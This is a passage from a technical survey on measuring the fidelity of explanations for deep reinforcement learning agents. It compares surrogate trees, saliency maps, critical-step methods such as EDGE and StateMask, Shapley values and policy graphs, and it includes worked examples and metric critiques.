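| Linear Model U-Tree | 0.467 | −155 | 13.83 | 146 | 0.019 | 98 |
| Original network | | −126 | | 176 | | 123 |

The Linear Model U-Tree played best on all three tasks but had the lowest error only on cart-pole. On Mountain Car, M5 with constant leaves had little more than half the U-Tree's error but scored −200, the worst possible result, because the car never reached the top.

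Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the states the trees learned from. The records covered the network's whole training, including the early period when it played badly. CART and M5 fit all of these records equally well. The Linear Model U-Tree learns from a stream of data and fits the latest part most closely, which was recorded after the network had become competent. When the researchers watched the CART and M5 trees play, they saw poor choices at critical moments, such as when the pole was tipping fast.

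A tree can also predict values with little error and still choose a different action from the network, because the choice depends only on which value is highest. Suppose the network's values are −30.0 for left and −30.3 for right. A tree that predicts −30.2 and −30.1 is off by only 0.2 each time but chooses right. A tree that predicts −35.0 and −35.3 is off by 5 each time but chooses left, as the network does. Value error is therefore a reasonable measure of how well the tree predicts the network's value estimates, but a poor measure of how well it predicts the network's actions. The later studies count matching actions instead.

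### Adding agreement to the reward

In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) copied networks that fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The network controls three marines against three opponents in the battle called 3m, and eight against eight in 8m. In the third battle, it controls two weak units that have to cooperate against one strong one.

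Their complaint about VIPER concerns its loss. With the weight w(s) from the account of VIPER above, the loss that a tree incurs in state s is

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = w(s)\cdot\mathbf{1}\left[\pi_E(s) \neq \pi_A(s)\right].$$

A tree that is too small to match the network in every state will fail to match it in states with low weights, so anyone who consults the tree in those states gets a wrong account of what the network does. Liu and colleagues consider the explanation to have failed whenever the tree's action differs from the network's.

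VIPER's loss counts disagreements with the network, though unequally, so their further claim that VIPER does not explicitly model fidelity is a little strong. A tree with zero loss would match the network in every state where the choice of action makes a difference. The criticism still has merit because no tree in these battles comes close to zero loss.

Their own method, *Fidelity-Induced Policy Extraction* (FIPE), subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the return:

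$$R_t = U_t - \eta\left(\pi_A(a_t \mid s_t) - \pi_E(a_t \mid s_t)\right)^2$$

U_t is the return from step t onwards, and π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. If both policies are deterministic, the squared term is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so η is the penalty for each disagreement. Suppose one tree has a return of 18 in a battle and disagrees with the network 30 times, while another has a return of 17 and disagrees 10 times. The first tree has the higher return, but with η = 0.1 the totals are 15 and 16, so the second, more faithful tree scores higher.

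The penalty affects which trees and data FIPE keeps, but not how a tree grows. In each round, a mixture of the network and the current tree plays the game to collect new data. FIPE then fits one tree to the earlier data and one to the new data, and keeps the tree with the higher penalised score. It stores at most ten trees, ranks them in short test matches and drops the weakest.

Liu and colleagues ran each method ten times from scratch and tested each result in 20 battles. They also tried FIPE with two other kinds of surrogate: a nearest-neighbour model, which copies what the network did in the most similar recorded states, and a support vector machine, which separates the actions by boundaries in the input space.

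| Surrogate | 3m: agreement | Battles won | 8m: agreement | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, DAgger | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree, VIPER | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, FIPE | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, FIPE | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine, FIPE | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

On 3m, FIPE's tree agreed with the network 23 points more often than VIPER's and also won more battles, so the penalty did not make it play worse. In the two-against-one battle, VIPER's explanations had a success rate of only about 40%, and FIPE's rate was considerably higher. FIPE also picks data and trees differently from VIPER, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

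In 8m, agreement ranges only from 76.5% to 79.1%, while the share of battles won ranges from under 1% to almost 79%. VIPER's tree and the support vector machine differ by 0.4 points in agreement but by 78 points in win rate. One possible reason is that most decisions in a large battle are easy to copy, but a few hard ones determine the outcome. Liu and colleagues attribute VIPER's low win rate to its sampling, which discards many states as unimportant and leaves too few examples of rare situations.

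The best performers on 8m may also explain little. Liu and colleagues count nearest neighbours and support vector machines as self-explaining, but neither gives a reader a short list of rules, especially with 8m's many inputs. The tree, which a person could read, won 24% of its battles.

### From 36 states to all of them

SILVER is a method that builds its surrogates from Shapley values. A *Shapley value* is a way of dividing the credit for a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features of a state, and the result is the policy's output. For n features,

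$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\left[v(B_\sigma \text{ and } i) - v(B_\sigma)\right],$$

where σ runs through every order in which we could learn the features, B_σ is the group of features that come before feature i in that order, and v is the average output of the policy when we know only the features named in the brackets. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when we learn feature i. Suppose the policy goes left with probability 0.5 on average, 0.8 once we know feature 1, 0.6 if we know only feature 2, and 1.0 when we know both. Learning feature 1 adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. Feature 2 gets 0.15, and the two values add up to the full change of 0.5.

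The original SILVER handled only tasks with two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* extended it to the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man (9 actions) and RoadRunner (18 actions). The agents were trained with DQN, which learns action values, or with PPO or A2C, which learn action probabilities. A neural network condensed the screen into 16 numbers, which the surrogate took as inputs.

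The method then went as follows:

1. Compute the Shapley values for states recorded over 1,000 episodes.
2. Sort the resulting lists of values into clusters, one per action.
3. For each pair of clusters, find the recorded state whose list is most nearly the same distance from both cluster centres.
4. Ask the original network for its action in each of these boundary states.
5. Fit a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to the answers.

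The extension is in step 4. The original SILVER inferred the action from the clusters' positions, which is ambiguous when there are more than two clusters.

Ms. Pac-Man's nine actions make only 36 pairs of clusters, so the method fitted each surrogate for that game to 36 states. RoadRunner's 18 actions make 153 pairs, and so 153 states. The RoadRunner tree mentioned earlier agreed with its network in only 54.7% of states, which is unsurprising with so few examples.

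*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary states and fits the same three kinds of surrogate to every state recorded in the network's episodes, with the network's action as the label. It now uses the Shapley values only to describe which features matter. The paper also adds LunarLander, whose eight inputs have plain meanings, such as height, speed and angle.

This table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the network's return:

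| Game and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

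Linear regression does so badly because it predicts the *number* of the action and rounds it. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the network fires the left engine in some states and the right engine in similar ones, linear regression averages the two actions to 2 and fires the main engine, which the network would not do in any of those states. Logistic regression avoids this by computing a separate score for each action.

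The mismatch between agreement and return is clearest for the DQN agent in LunarLander. The tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, yet the tree earned less than half the network's return, while the logistic regression earned almost twice as much as the network. Percentages of return can exaggerate differences because LunarLander scores may be near or below zero. If the network had scored 50, the logistic regression would have scored 99 and the linear regression −736. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary check. That suits a surrogate meant to replace the network, but if the logistic regression is meant to explain the network, the relevant measure is its 73.0% agreement.

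The ReShap scores also come from larger trees than the printed ones. Qian and colleagues computed agreement and return with the full trees, but cut the printed trees to three levels so that people can read them. The short trees may be nearly as good in places. For example, one leaf of the printed tree for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man covers 76,141 recorded states, and the network took the same action in 99.7% of them. Still, the full tree's fidelity score doesn't apply to the short tree, so a reader who has only the short tree needs a separate score for it.

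### Testing whether people can read the tree

SILVER's user study had 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, and ReShap's had 50 participants. Both studies had the same design and used only the tree for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man. Participants saw the tree and four game states and worked out which action the tree would take in each state. The researchers recorded each participant's answers and times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

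One of ReShap's questions lists feature 12 as 6,892.5, feature 4 as 765.0 and feature 2 as 6,187.5. In the tree from the SILVER study, the reader checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, feature 4 at most 2,304.7 and feature 2 at most 6,694.6. All three are, so the path ends at action 7. The reader only has to compare numbers. Nobody knows what feature 12 represents, because the 16 features come out of a neural network without names.

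The two papers conclude that their surrogates preserve human understanding and trust. But the researchers marked each answer against the tree's action, not the network's. This tests *simulatability*, whether a person can work out a model's action by hand in reasonable time. An equally short tree that agreed with the network in half of all states would have done just as well. The trust ratings are evidence about plausibility.

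The 50 participants in the ReShap study seem to have read the older SILVER tree, in which case their answers are not evidence about ReShap's. The study's four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, which fit the SILVER tree. The worked example for ReShap's own tree checks features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds of 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08.

### When one action dominates

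In ReShap's experiments on the two Atari games, the A2C agent for Ms. Pac-Man took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and the one for RoadRunner took action 4 in all 278,159. The tree fitted to each agent is therefore a single leaf that always predicts that action, and it agrees with the agent 100% of the time. The tree is perfectly faithful to the agent in those states, but any method would have found the same rule, so the score is no evidence that the method works. Qian and colleagues rightly set these runs aside.

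The problem is harder to notice when the agent is only nearly constant. Suppose an elevator network continues in 95 states out of 100 and stops in 5. The rule "always continue" has an agreement score of 95%, but the building manager can't use it to predict when the car stops. A decision tree that tests features of the state could have the same score. If it stops in six states, including three of the network's five, it misses two stops and adds three false ones, which makes five disagreements and a score of 95%.

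Cohen's kappa, a statistic that researchers in many fields use to compare two raters, separates the two:

$$\kappa = \frac{F - F_c}{1 - F_c}, \qquad F_c = \sum_a p_E(a)\,p_A(a)$$

F is the action agreement, and p_E(a) and p_A(a) are the shares of states in which the explanation and the agent take action a. F_c is the agreement we would expect if the explanation took each action as often as it does now but in randomly chosen states. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

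For "always continue", F_c is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95, so kappa is 0. For the tree, F_c is 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.896, and kappa is 0.054 / 0.104, or about 0.52. A better tree is added here for comparison:

| Explanation | Stops matched | False stops | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0 of 5 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Tree | 3 of 5 | 3 | 95% | 0.52 |
| Better tree | 4 of 5 | 1 | 98% | 0.79 |

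The elevator rule in the table near the start, which agreed with the agent in eight out of ten states, has a kappa of 0.58. For ReShap's A2C agents, F and F_c are both 1, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. That seems right, since an agent that always takes the same action has no variation for an explanation to capture.

FIPE, SILVER and ReShap all report raw agreement, which is hard to interpret because it isn't corrected for chance. The LunarLander tree, for example, scored 78.0%. If the agent and the tree each used the four actions equally often, chance agreement would be 25% and kappa would be a respectable 0.71. But if the agent fired its main engine 75% of the time, always guessing "main engine" would score 75%, which is above the logistic regression's 73.0% and only three points below the tree. The narrow band of scores on 8m might have a similar cause, if the units take the same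 action for much of the battle.

Kappa also has weaknesses. When an action is rare, the value depends on a handful of states. If the tree in the example matched two stops instead of three, its agreement would fall by one point and its kappa from 0.52 to 0.37. Kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious, unlike VIPER's loss. The most useful thing to publish alongside the total is probably the agreement for each action, because readers can understand "it matched none of the five stops" without knowing statistics.

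### Actions on a continuous scale

In many control tasks the agent sets a quantity, such as a force or a steering angle, and does not choose from a list. Two policies will then almost never give exactly the same number, and even an excellent copy would have an action agreement near zero. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, measure fidelity by the size of the difference instead, typically as the mean squared error:

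$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\pi_A(s_i) - \pi_E(s_i)\right)^2$$

When an action has several components, such as the forces on several joints, the average also includes the error in each component. Lower values are better, and large errors count much more than small ones.

ORCAID turns a network into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the action is this linear formula". The conditions come from an *oblique* decision tree, in which a single test can combine features, such as "position + 2 × velocity < 0.5". A tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate such a slanted boundary with a staircase of many tests. To choose a test, ORCAID tries many random dividing planes, fits a linear formula on each side and keeps the plane with the smallest squared error. If that error is still too large, an evolutionary search adjusts the plane. ORCAID then deletes features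 that contribute little and merges neighbouring regions.

An agent passes through some states, such as those near the start, far more often than others. To keep these from dominating the fit, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use training data that do not follow the network's own state distribution. They group the visited states into clusters, draw cluster centres with equal probability, add a little random noise and record the network's action in each resulting state. They run this procedure inside a DAgger loop. The surrogate covers unusual states better as a result, but is somewhat less accurate where the agent spends most of its time.

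On nine control tasks, ORCAID's rules followed the network more closely than those of rival methods, maintained its performance and had fewer parameters. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the rules to improve the original network. Their performance target suits an explanation better than ReShap's does. They want the ratio of the surrogate's return to the network's to be close to 1, so a surrogate with twice the network's return would count as a mismatch.

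Squared error has its own version of the constant guess. Suppose an agent can set any acceleration between −1 and 1 but nearly always stays close to 0.5, with a variance of 0.01. Somebody who always guesses 0.5 has a mean squared error of about 0.01, which looks tiny on that scale. The usual correction is to divide by the variance of the agent's actions:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}(\pi_A)}$$

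The constant guess then scores 0. A copy with an error of 0.008 scores 0.2, meaning it accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the agent's actions.

Even a corrected error can miss a difference in how smoothly two controllers act. In the physics-aware distillation study mentioned earlier, the tree's abrupt pushes and the network's smooth ones both kept the pole up, so return does not reveal the difference. Squared error should, as long as the tree's forces are far from the network's. But if one copy of the network always pushes 0.1 too hard and another alternates between 0.1 too hard and 0.1 too soft, both have a mean squared error of 0.01, even though the first moves much as the network does and the second shakes. Telling them apart requires comparing how much the action changes from each step to the next, which matters a good deal if the force comes from a real motor.

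## Saliency maps and critical moments: testing by removal

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that influenced an agent's decision. Some methods instead pick out the most important moments in an episode. Researchers can't score either kind of explanation on action agreement, so they use removal tests.

### How a saliency map is made

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents that play Atari games from an 80 × 80 grey image. At each step, the agent's network computes one number for each action, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The higher an action's logit, the more likely the agent is to take it. Measuring how much one spot in the image matters takes three steps:

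1. Blur a small area around the spot and leave the rest of the image sharp.
2. Run the network on the blurred image.
3. Compare the new logits with the original ones.

The saliency of the spot is half the sum of the squared changes:

$$S(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(z_a(I) - z_a(I'_{ij})\right)^2$$

Here z_a is the logit for action a, I is the original image, and I′ is the image blurred around the point (i, j). Greydanus and colleagues repeated this for every fifth pixel in each direction and coloured the image by the results. They made a second map in the same way for the network's estimate of future reward. They chose blurring because covering the ball with a grey square would add new edges, whereas blurring only makes the ball's position less certain.

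A bright spot doesn't always mean that the agent would have acted differently. Suppose the logits are 5, 1 and 0, and blurring a spot raises all three by 2. The saliency is 6, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. Another blur that changes logits of 1.0 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 1.0 makes the agent prefer a different action, yet the saliency is only 0.01.

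Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's next move. Control agents had random hint pixels. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but in all three games the saliency maps clearly showed that the agents with real hints were responding to them. This is good evidence that the method can find an input on which an agent relies heavily, though that is much easier than working out how the agent uses the input.

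### What people inferred from the maps

One of the agents beat the built-in Pong opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves. This is plausible, but the ball may have had low saliency because the blur affected only the current frame, and the agent's memory of earlier frames already supplied the ball's position. A match against a different opponent would have been a better test.

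*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. All 46 said that the agent was focusing on the highlighted regions, and 40 also included an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with any further experiment.

Some of the claims would be hard to test. One paper claimed that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and another that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly passed enough cars. By contrast, one of the three tested claims was that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. The researchers placed an extra pellet beside the usual path, and the agent went past without eating it.

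### Changing the game instead of the image

Atrey and colleagues tested three more claims by changing the game itself. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers move any object or alter any number. The game then draws the new frame, so the image is consistent with its rules, unlike a blurred image. They trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, and made three kinds of saliency map, based on blurring, on masking whole objects, and on gradients, which measure how sensitive the logits are to each pixel.

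In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball can bounce around behind it. People had inferred that agents learn to aim at tunnels because saliency maps often highlight them. If so, a tunnel somewhere else should also be highlighted. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. The tunnel's saliency fell when they moved it left and rose when they moved it right, and moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

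In Amidar, the agent has to cover every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The maps highlighted the score display almost as strongly as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change reduced the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but by different amounts. The saliency of the score hardly changed. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. (The text of the paper describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, while its table has all but one significant. They are weak either way.)

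The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, since enemies seemed to light up as they approached. This table shows the correlation between each enemy's distance and its saliency, first in recorded play and then when the researchers moved the enemies themselves. A negative number means that closer enemies were more salient, as the claim predicts:

| Enemy | Blur map, recorded | Blur map, moved | Object map, recorded | Object map, moved |
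|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.13 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −0.03 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.06 |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that there is no real relationship between an enemy's distance and its salience. That is slightly too strong for the blur maps, where closer enemies did tend to be more salient in recorded play. But when the researchers moved the enemies, salience did not consistently rise or fall with distance, so distance probably did not cause the tendency.

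All three inferences failed. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the Amidar agent, but not which changes to the score would do harm. In Breakout, the researchers measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at tunnels, at least in some places. The experiment shows only that a highlighted tunnel is poor evidence that it does. The study tested one agent for each of two games, which is too few to estimate how often such inferences fail. But 43 of the 46 published claims were made without an experiment to check whether they were true of the agent. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by experiment.

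### Picking out critical moments

A saliency map describes one frame. Two later methods, EDGE and StateMask, look for the time steps that mattered most to the result of a whole episode.

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict the final reward from recorded states and actions. A neural network summarises each step, and a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, turns the summaries into one number per step, taking into account how similar the steps and episodes are. The prediction is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weights show how important each step is. In the version used for the main tests, the weights are the same for every episode, so EDGE might mark step 60 as critical in every game of Pong. This makes sense only if most games follow a similar course.

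*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, the mask, which at each step either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. The mask is trained to keep the expected return as close as possible to the agent's usual return, and a bonus can reward it for replacing more actions. The critical steps are those where the mask is least likely to replace the agent's action. In Pong, for instance, the agent can move at random for a while after hitting the ball away, but not when the ball is about to reach its paddle.

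*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that EDGE learns from recordings, so it depends on their quality and has little basis for judging states they don't contain. StateMask avoids this problem by learning from playing the game, but it needs a simulator where random actions do no harm.

### The replay test

If researchers simply edited an action in a recording, the rest of the recording would no longer make sense, because later states depend on earlier actions. Guo and colleagues therefore replay the game:

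1. Take the K steps that the explanation ranks as most important, and find the longest unbroken run among them. Call its length l.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
3. Take random actions for l steps.
4. Let the agent play on to the end, and record how much the final reward has changed. Call the size of this change d.

The fidelity score is

$$F_{\text{removal}} = \log\frac{d / d_{\max}}{l / T},$$

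where d_max is the largest possible change in reward and T is the length of the episode. A high score means that a small part of the episode had a large effect. This is the version that Cheng and colleagues use. Guo and colleagues give the score the opposite sign, so in their results lower is better.

Suppose a round of Pong lasts 200 steps and is worth 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Two explanations each pick out a run of steps, and for comparison we also pick steps at random. The changes in reward are averages over many rounds:

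| Steps replaced | Length | Average change in reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 10 | 0.60 | 2.48 |
| Random run | 10 | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| Second explanation | 40 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Random run | 40 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Random single step | 1 | 0.025 | 1.61 |

The score in the first row is log(0.60 / 0.05) = log 12 = 2.48. At equal length, the first explanation's steps have four times the effect of random ones, and the second explanation's have 1.8 times. A score of 1.50 means little without the random baseline, because even a single step picked at random scores 1.61, although it changes the result of only one round in forty. A method that marks scattered steps, with no long run among them, could therefore score well without finding anything important. The published comparisons are mainly with other explanation methods, not random steps.

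In games that can only be won or lost, d is 0 if the random actions don't change a round's result, and its logarithm is then minus infinity. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to average the changes first, as in the table, or add a small constant.

### Results with EDGE and StateMask

Guo and colleagues found that EDGE had the best fidelity in all three of their main games, Pong and two contests between simulated humanoid robots. In Pong, the saliency methods it was compared with were at a disadvantage because they were explaining a network that had learned to predict a win every time. Two years later, Cheng and colleagues found that StateMask scored better than EDGE and two other methods in all ten of their games. For each game, they used 500 episodes and set K at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the steps.

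Both papers also tested the explanations by attacking the agent. They forced it to take random actions at the critical steps and measured how far its win rate fell. These are the results from Cheng and colleagues with 10% of steps under attack, in percentage points. "Highest value" picks the states from which the agent expects the most reward, and "value gap" picks those where the best action is much better than the average one:

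| Game | EDGE | Highest value | Value gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (robots) | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |

StateMask did best in every game, but its lead depends on the number of steps attacked. With 30% of steps attacked in StarCraft II, all four methods reduced the agent's performance by exactly 97 points.

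The results for EDGE in You-Shall-Not-Pass are harder to explain. Guo and colleagues reported a fall of 35.1 points with 30 steps under attack, or 15% of a full-length episode. Cheng and colleagues reported falls of only 2.6 points at 10% and 11.7 points at 30%. Both took their agents from the same public collection, and their results for EDGE in Pong were close. Comparisons between methods may therefore depend a good deal on who sets up the experiment.

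Cheng and colleagues also tested plausibility by showing 41 people videos with the critical steps marked and asking which explanation best matched their intuition. For a strong agent, 71% chose StateMask, and for a weaker one, 59% did.

The test's meaning has changed in later work. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), which extends the approach to groups of agents, reports a fidelity of 0.91 in Connect 4, compared with 0.78 for StateMask and 0.63 for EDGE. These figures are not comparable with the earlier scores, because "fidelity" here means how similarly the agents behave when the same critical states are masked. The paper also randomises actions at critical steps and seems to treat a smaller fall in reward as better, whereas in the replay test a smaller fall would mean that the method had picked the wrong steps.

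### Problems with the removal test

The replay test has an advantage over blurring because the game can produce every state in it. But after a run of random actions, the agent may be in a situation it never met in training. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, each action sets 17 continuous values that drive a running robot's body. Random values would probably make the robot fall at many points in the race, whether or not the agent's decision at that point was important. The drop in return therefore reflects both how much the replaced actions mattered and how badly the agent recovers. Replacing each action with the agent's second choice would be a gentler test and might rank the steps differently.

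Two removal scores can also rank methods differently. The supplement to *EDGE* includes a second score, which keeps only the top-ranked steps of an episode, sets the rest to zero, and checks whether the model that predicts the reward still gets the right result. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a saliency method beat EDGE on this score, although EDGE won the replay test. The results are compatible because the second score tests an explanation of that model, while the replay test concerns the agent. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' experiment with decision trees, described earlier, found large errors in removal scores even when the correct explanation was known.

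A useful complementary test is to alter the steps that the explanation marks as unimportant and check that little changes. StateMask does well on this test. Across the ten games, the return with the mask in place differed from the agent's usual return by 5.2% on average and 15.0% at most. But the mask was trained to keep the return unchanged. In five of the games, Cheng and colleagues also set the bonus for replacing actions to zero, so training did not reward frequent replacement, and an unchanged return is weaker evidence in those games. They acknowledge that the method may miss important steps whose good and bad effects cancel out.

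The most serious limitation is that a large fall in return shows that a moment was important, but not why the agent acted as it did. In Pong, both methods identify the moments when the ball reaches the agent's paddle as critical. That would be true of almost any competent player, whether it tracks the ball or has memorised a sequence of moves. An explanation could therefore score well by describing the game while revealing very little about the agent.

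Guo and colleagues partly address this with an experiment on a You-Shall-Not-Pass runner that kept losing to an opponent trained to confuse it, for example by deliberately falling over. In the lost games, EDGE marked the steps where the opponent behaved strangely. When the researchers hid the opponent from the runner at those steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35.3 points, compared with 8.5 to 25.4 points for steps chosen by other methods. This test is more informative than the replay test because it changes a specific input. It shows that the runner was losing partly because of what it saw its opponent do.

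*Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) explains outcomes other than the final reward. The user chooses any condition that holds at the end of a sequence, and the method finds the actions that mattered most for it by working out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at each point. The resulting explanation is more specific than a fall in reward, but the method requires exact knowledge of how the environment responds to each action. *RICE* (2024) uses StateMask to help improve an agent's training, where it is enough to know which moments are important, even without knowing why.

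### Shapley values over realistic states

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) points out that methods that alter inputs separately, such as blurring one spot at a time, can miss inputs that matter jointly. Suppose an agent stops if either of two warning lights is on. When both are on, hiding one makes no difference, so both lights get a saliency of zero. Shapley values, which ReShap used to describe its agents, avoid this problem by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which we could learn the features. If each light is on half the time, independently of the other, each gets a Shapley value of 0.125 when both are on.

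To compute a Shapley value, we need the policy's average output when some features are unknown, so we have to choose which values those features might take. If we fill them in independently, the network may receive combinations that never occur. To avoid this, Beechey and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, average only over states that the agent reaches and that match the known features. For example, if we know only the ball's position in a game, we average the agent's choices over all the states it visits with the ball in that position.

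But this solution can give credit to features that the agent ignores. Take the earlier elevator network, which stops wherever no other car is near, and suppose that in ordinary traffic a long wait always coincides with there being no car nearby. Both conditions hold in half of all states. In a state where they hold, the network stops. The first four rows give the average probability of stopping when we know only the features listed:

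| | Realistic states only | Features filled in independently |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long wait known | 1 | 0.5 |
| No car nearby known | 1 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the long wait** | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Shapley value of no car nearby** | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the calculation uses only realistic states, the waiting time gets half the credit even though the network never uses it. The other calculation gives the right reason because it includes states with both a long wait and a car nearby. Those states would have shown that the explanation given to the building manager was false. Unusual states are valuable for finding an agent's reasons, as long as they are possible. Toybox can create such states for some Atari games, whereas blurring produces images that would never appear in a game.

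*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses Shapley values to explain an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately. The distinction is useful because a feature can strongly affect which action the agent chooses but have almost no effect on its return, as when two routes are equally good.

The main practical obstacle is computation time, because an exact calculation has to consider every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. The elevator's 31 features have about 2.1 billion subsets, and an image with thousands of pixels has far too many for an exact calculation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one way to avoid this calculation, which is to train a model that predicts the Shapley values of all the features at once. If that model is a neural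 network, the explanation comes from a second black box, whose errors also have to be measured.

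## Policy graphs: building a second agent from the explanation

A *policy graph* is a diagram of the situations an agent meets, with arrows showing what the agent does in each and where that leads. Unlike a saliency map, it gives an action for every situation it includes, so researchers can build a second agent that follows the graph and compare its behavior with the original agent's.

### Building a small graph

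*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) defines a policy graph by how likely the agent is to take each action in a given situation and how likely that action is to lead to each next situation. To estimate these probabilities, researchers choose a few yes-or-no statements about the state, called *predicates*. They then run the agent and record at every step which predicates are true, what the agent does and which predicates are true afterwards.

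Suppose we explain an elevator agent with two predicates, "someone at the next floor has waited more than 30 seconds" and "another car is near". These give four possible descriptions. A record of 100 decisions might look like this:

| Description | Visits | Stopped | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short wait, no car near | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Short wait, car near | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Long wait, no car near | 30 | 21 | 9 |
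| Long wait, car near | 10 | 2 | 8 |

After a long wait with no car near, the agent stopped 21 times out of 30, a probability of 0.7. If 6 of those 21 stops led to another floor with the same description, the arrow for that move gets a probability of 6/21, or about 0.29.

*Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) uses policy graphs to answer three kinds of question, following a method that Hayes and Shah proposed in 2017. For "What will you do here?", the method returns the agent's most frequent action. For "When do you stop?", it returns the state descriptions in which stopping is most likely. For "Why didn't you stop here?", it finds a similar description in which the agent usually stops and returns the difference between the two. For a floor with a long wait and another car nearby, the answer would be "because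 another car is near".

### The ceiling

The agent in the table stopped at 21 floors with a long wait and no car near, and passed 9 others with the same description. If the graph gives "stop" for this description it matches the agent 21 times, and if it gives "continue" it matches 9 times. No graph over these four descriptions can match all 30 decisions. The highest possible action agreement is

$$F_{\max} = \sum_d P(d)\,\max_a P(a \mid d),$$

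where P(d) is the share of visits with description d and P(a | d) is the share of those visits in which the agent takes action a. Here the ceiling is (34 + 20 + 21 + 8) / 100, or 83%. The rule "always continue" would score 71%.

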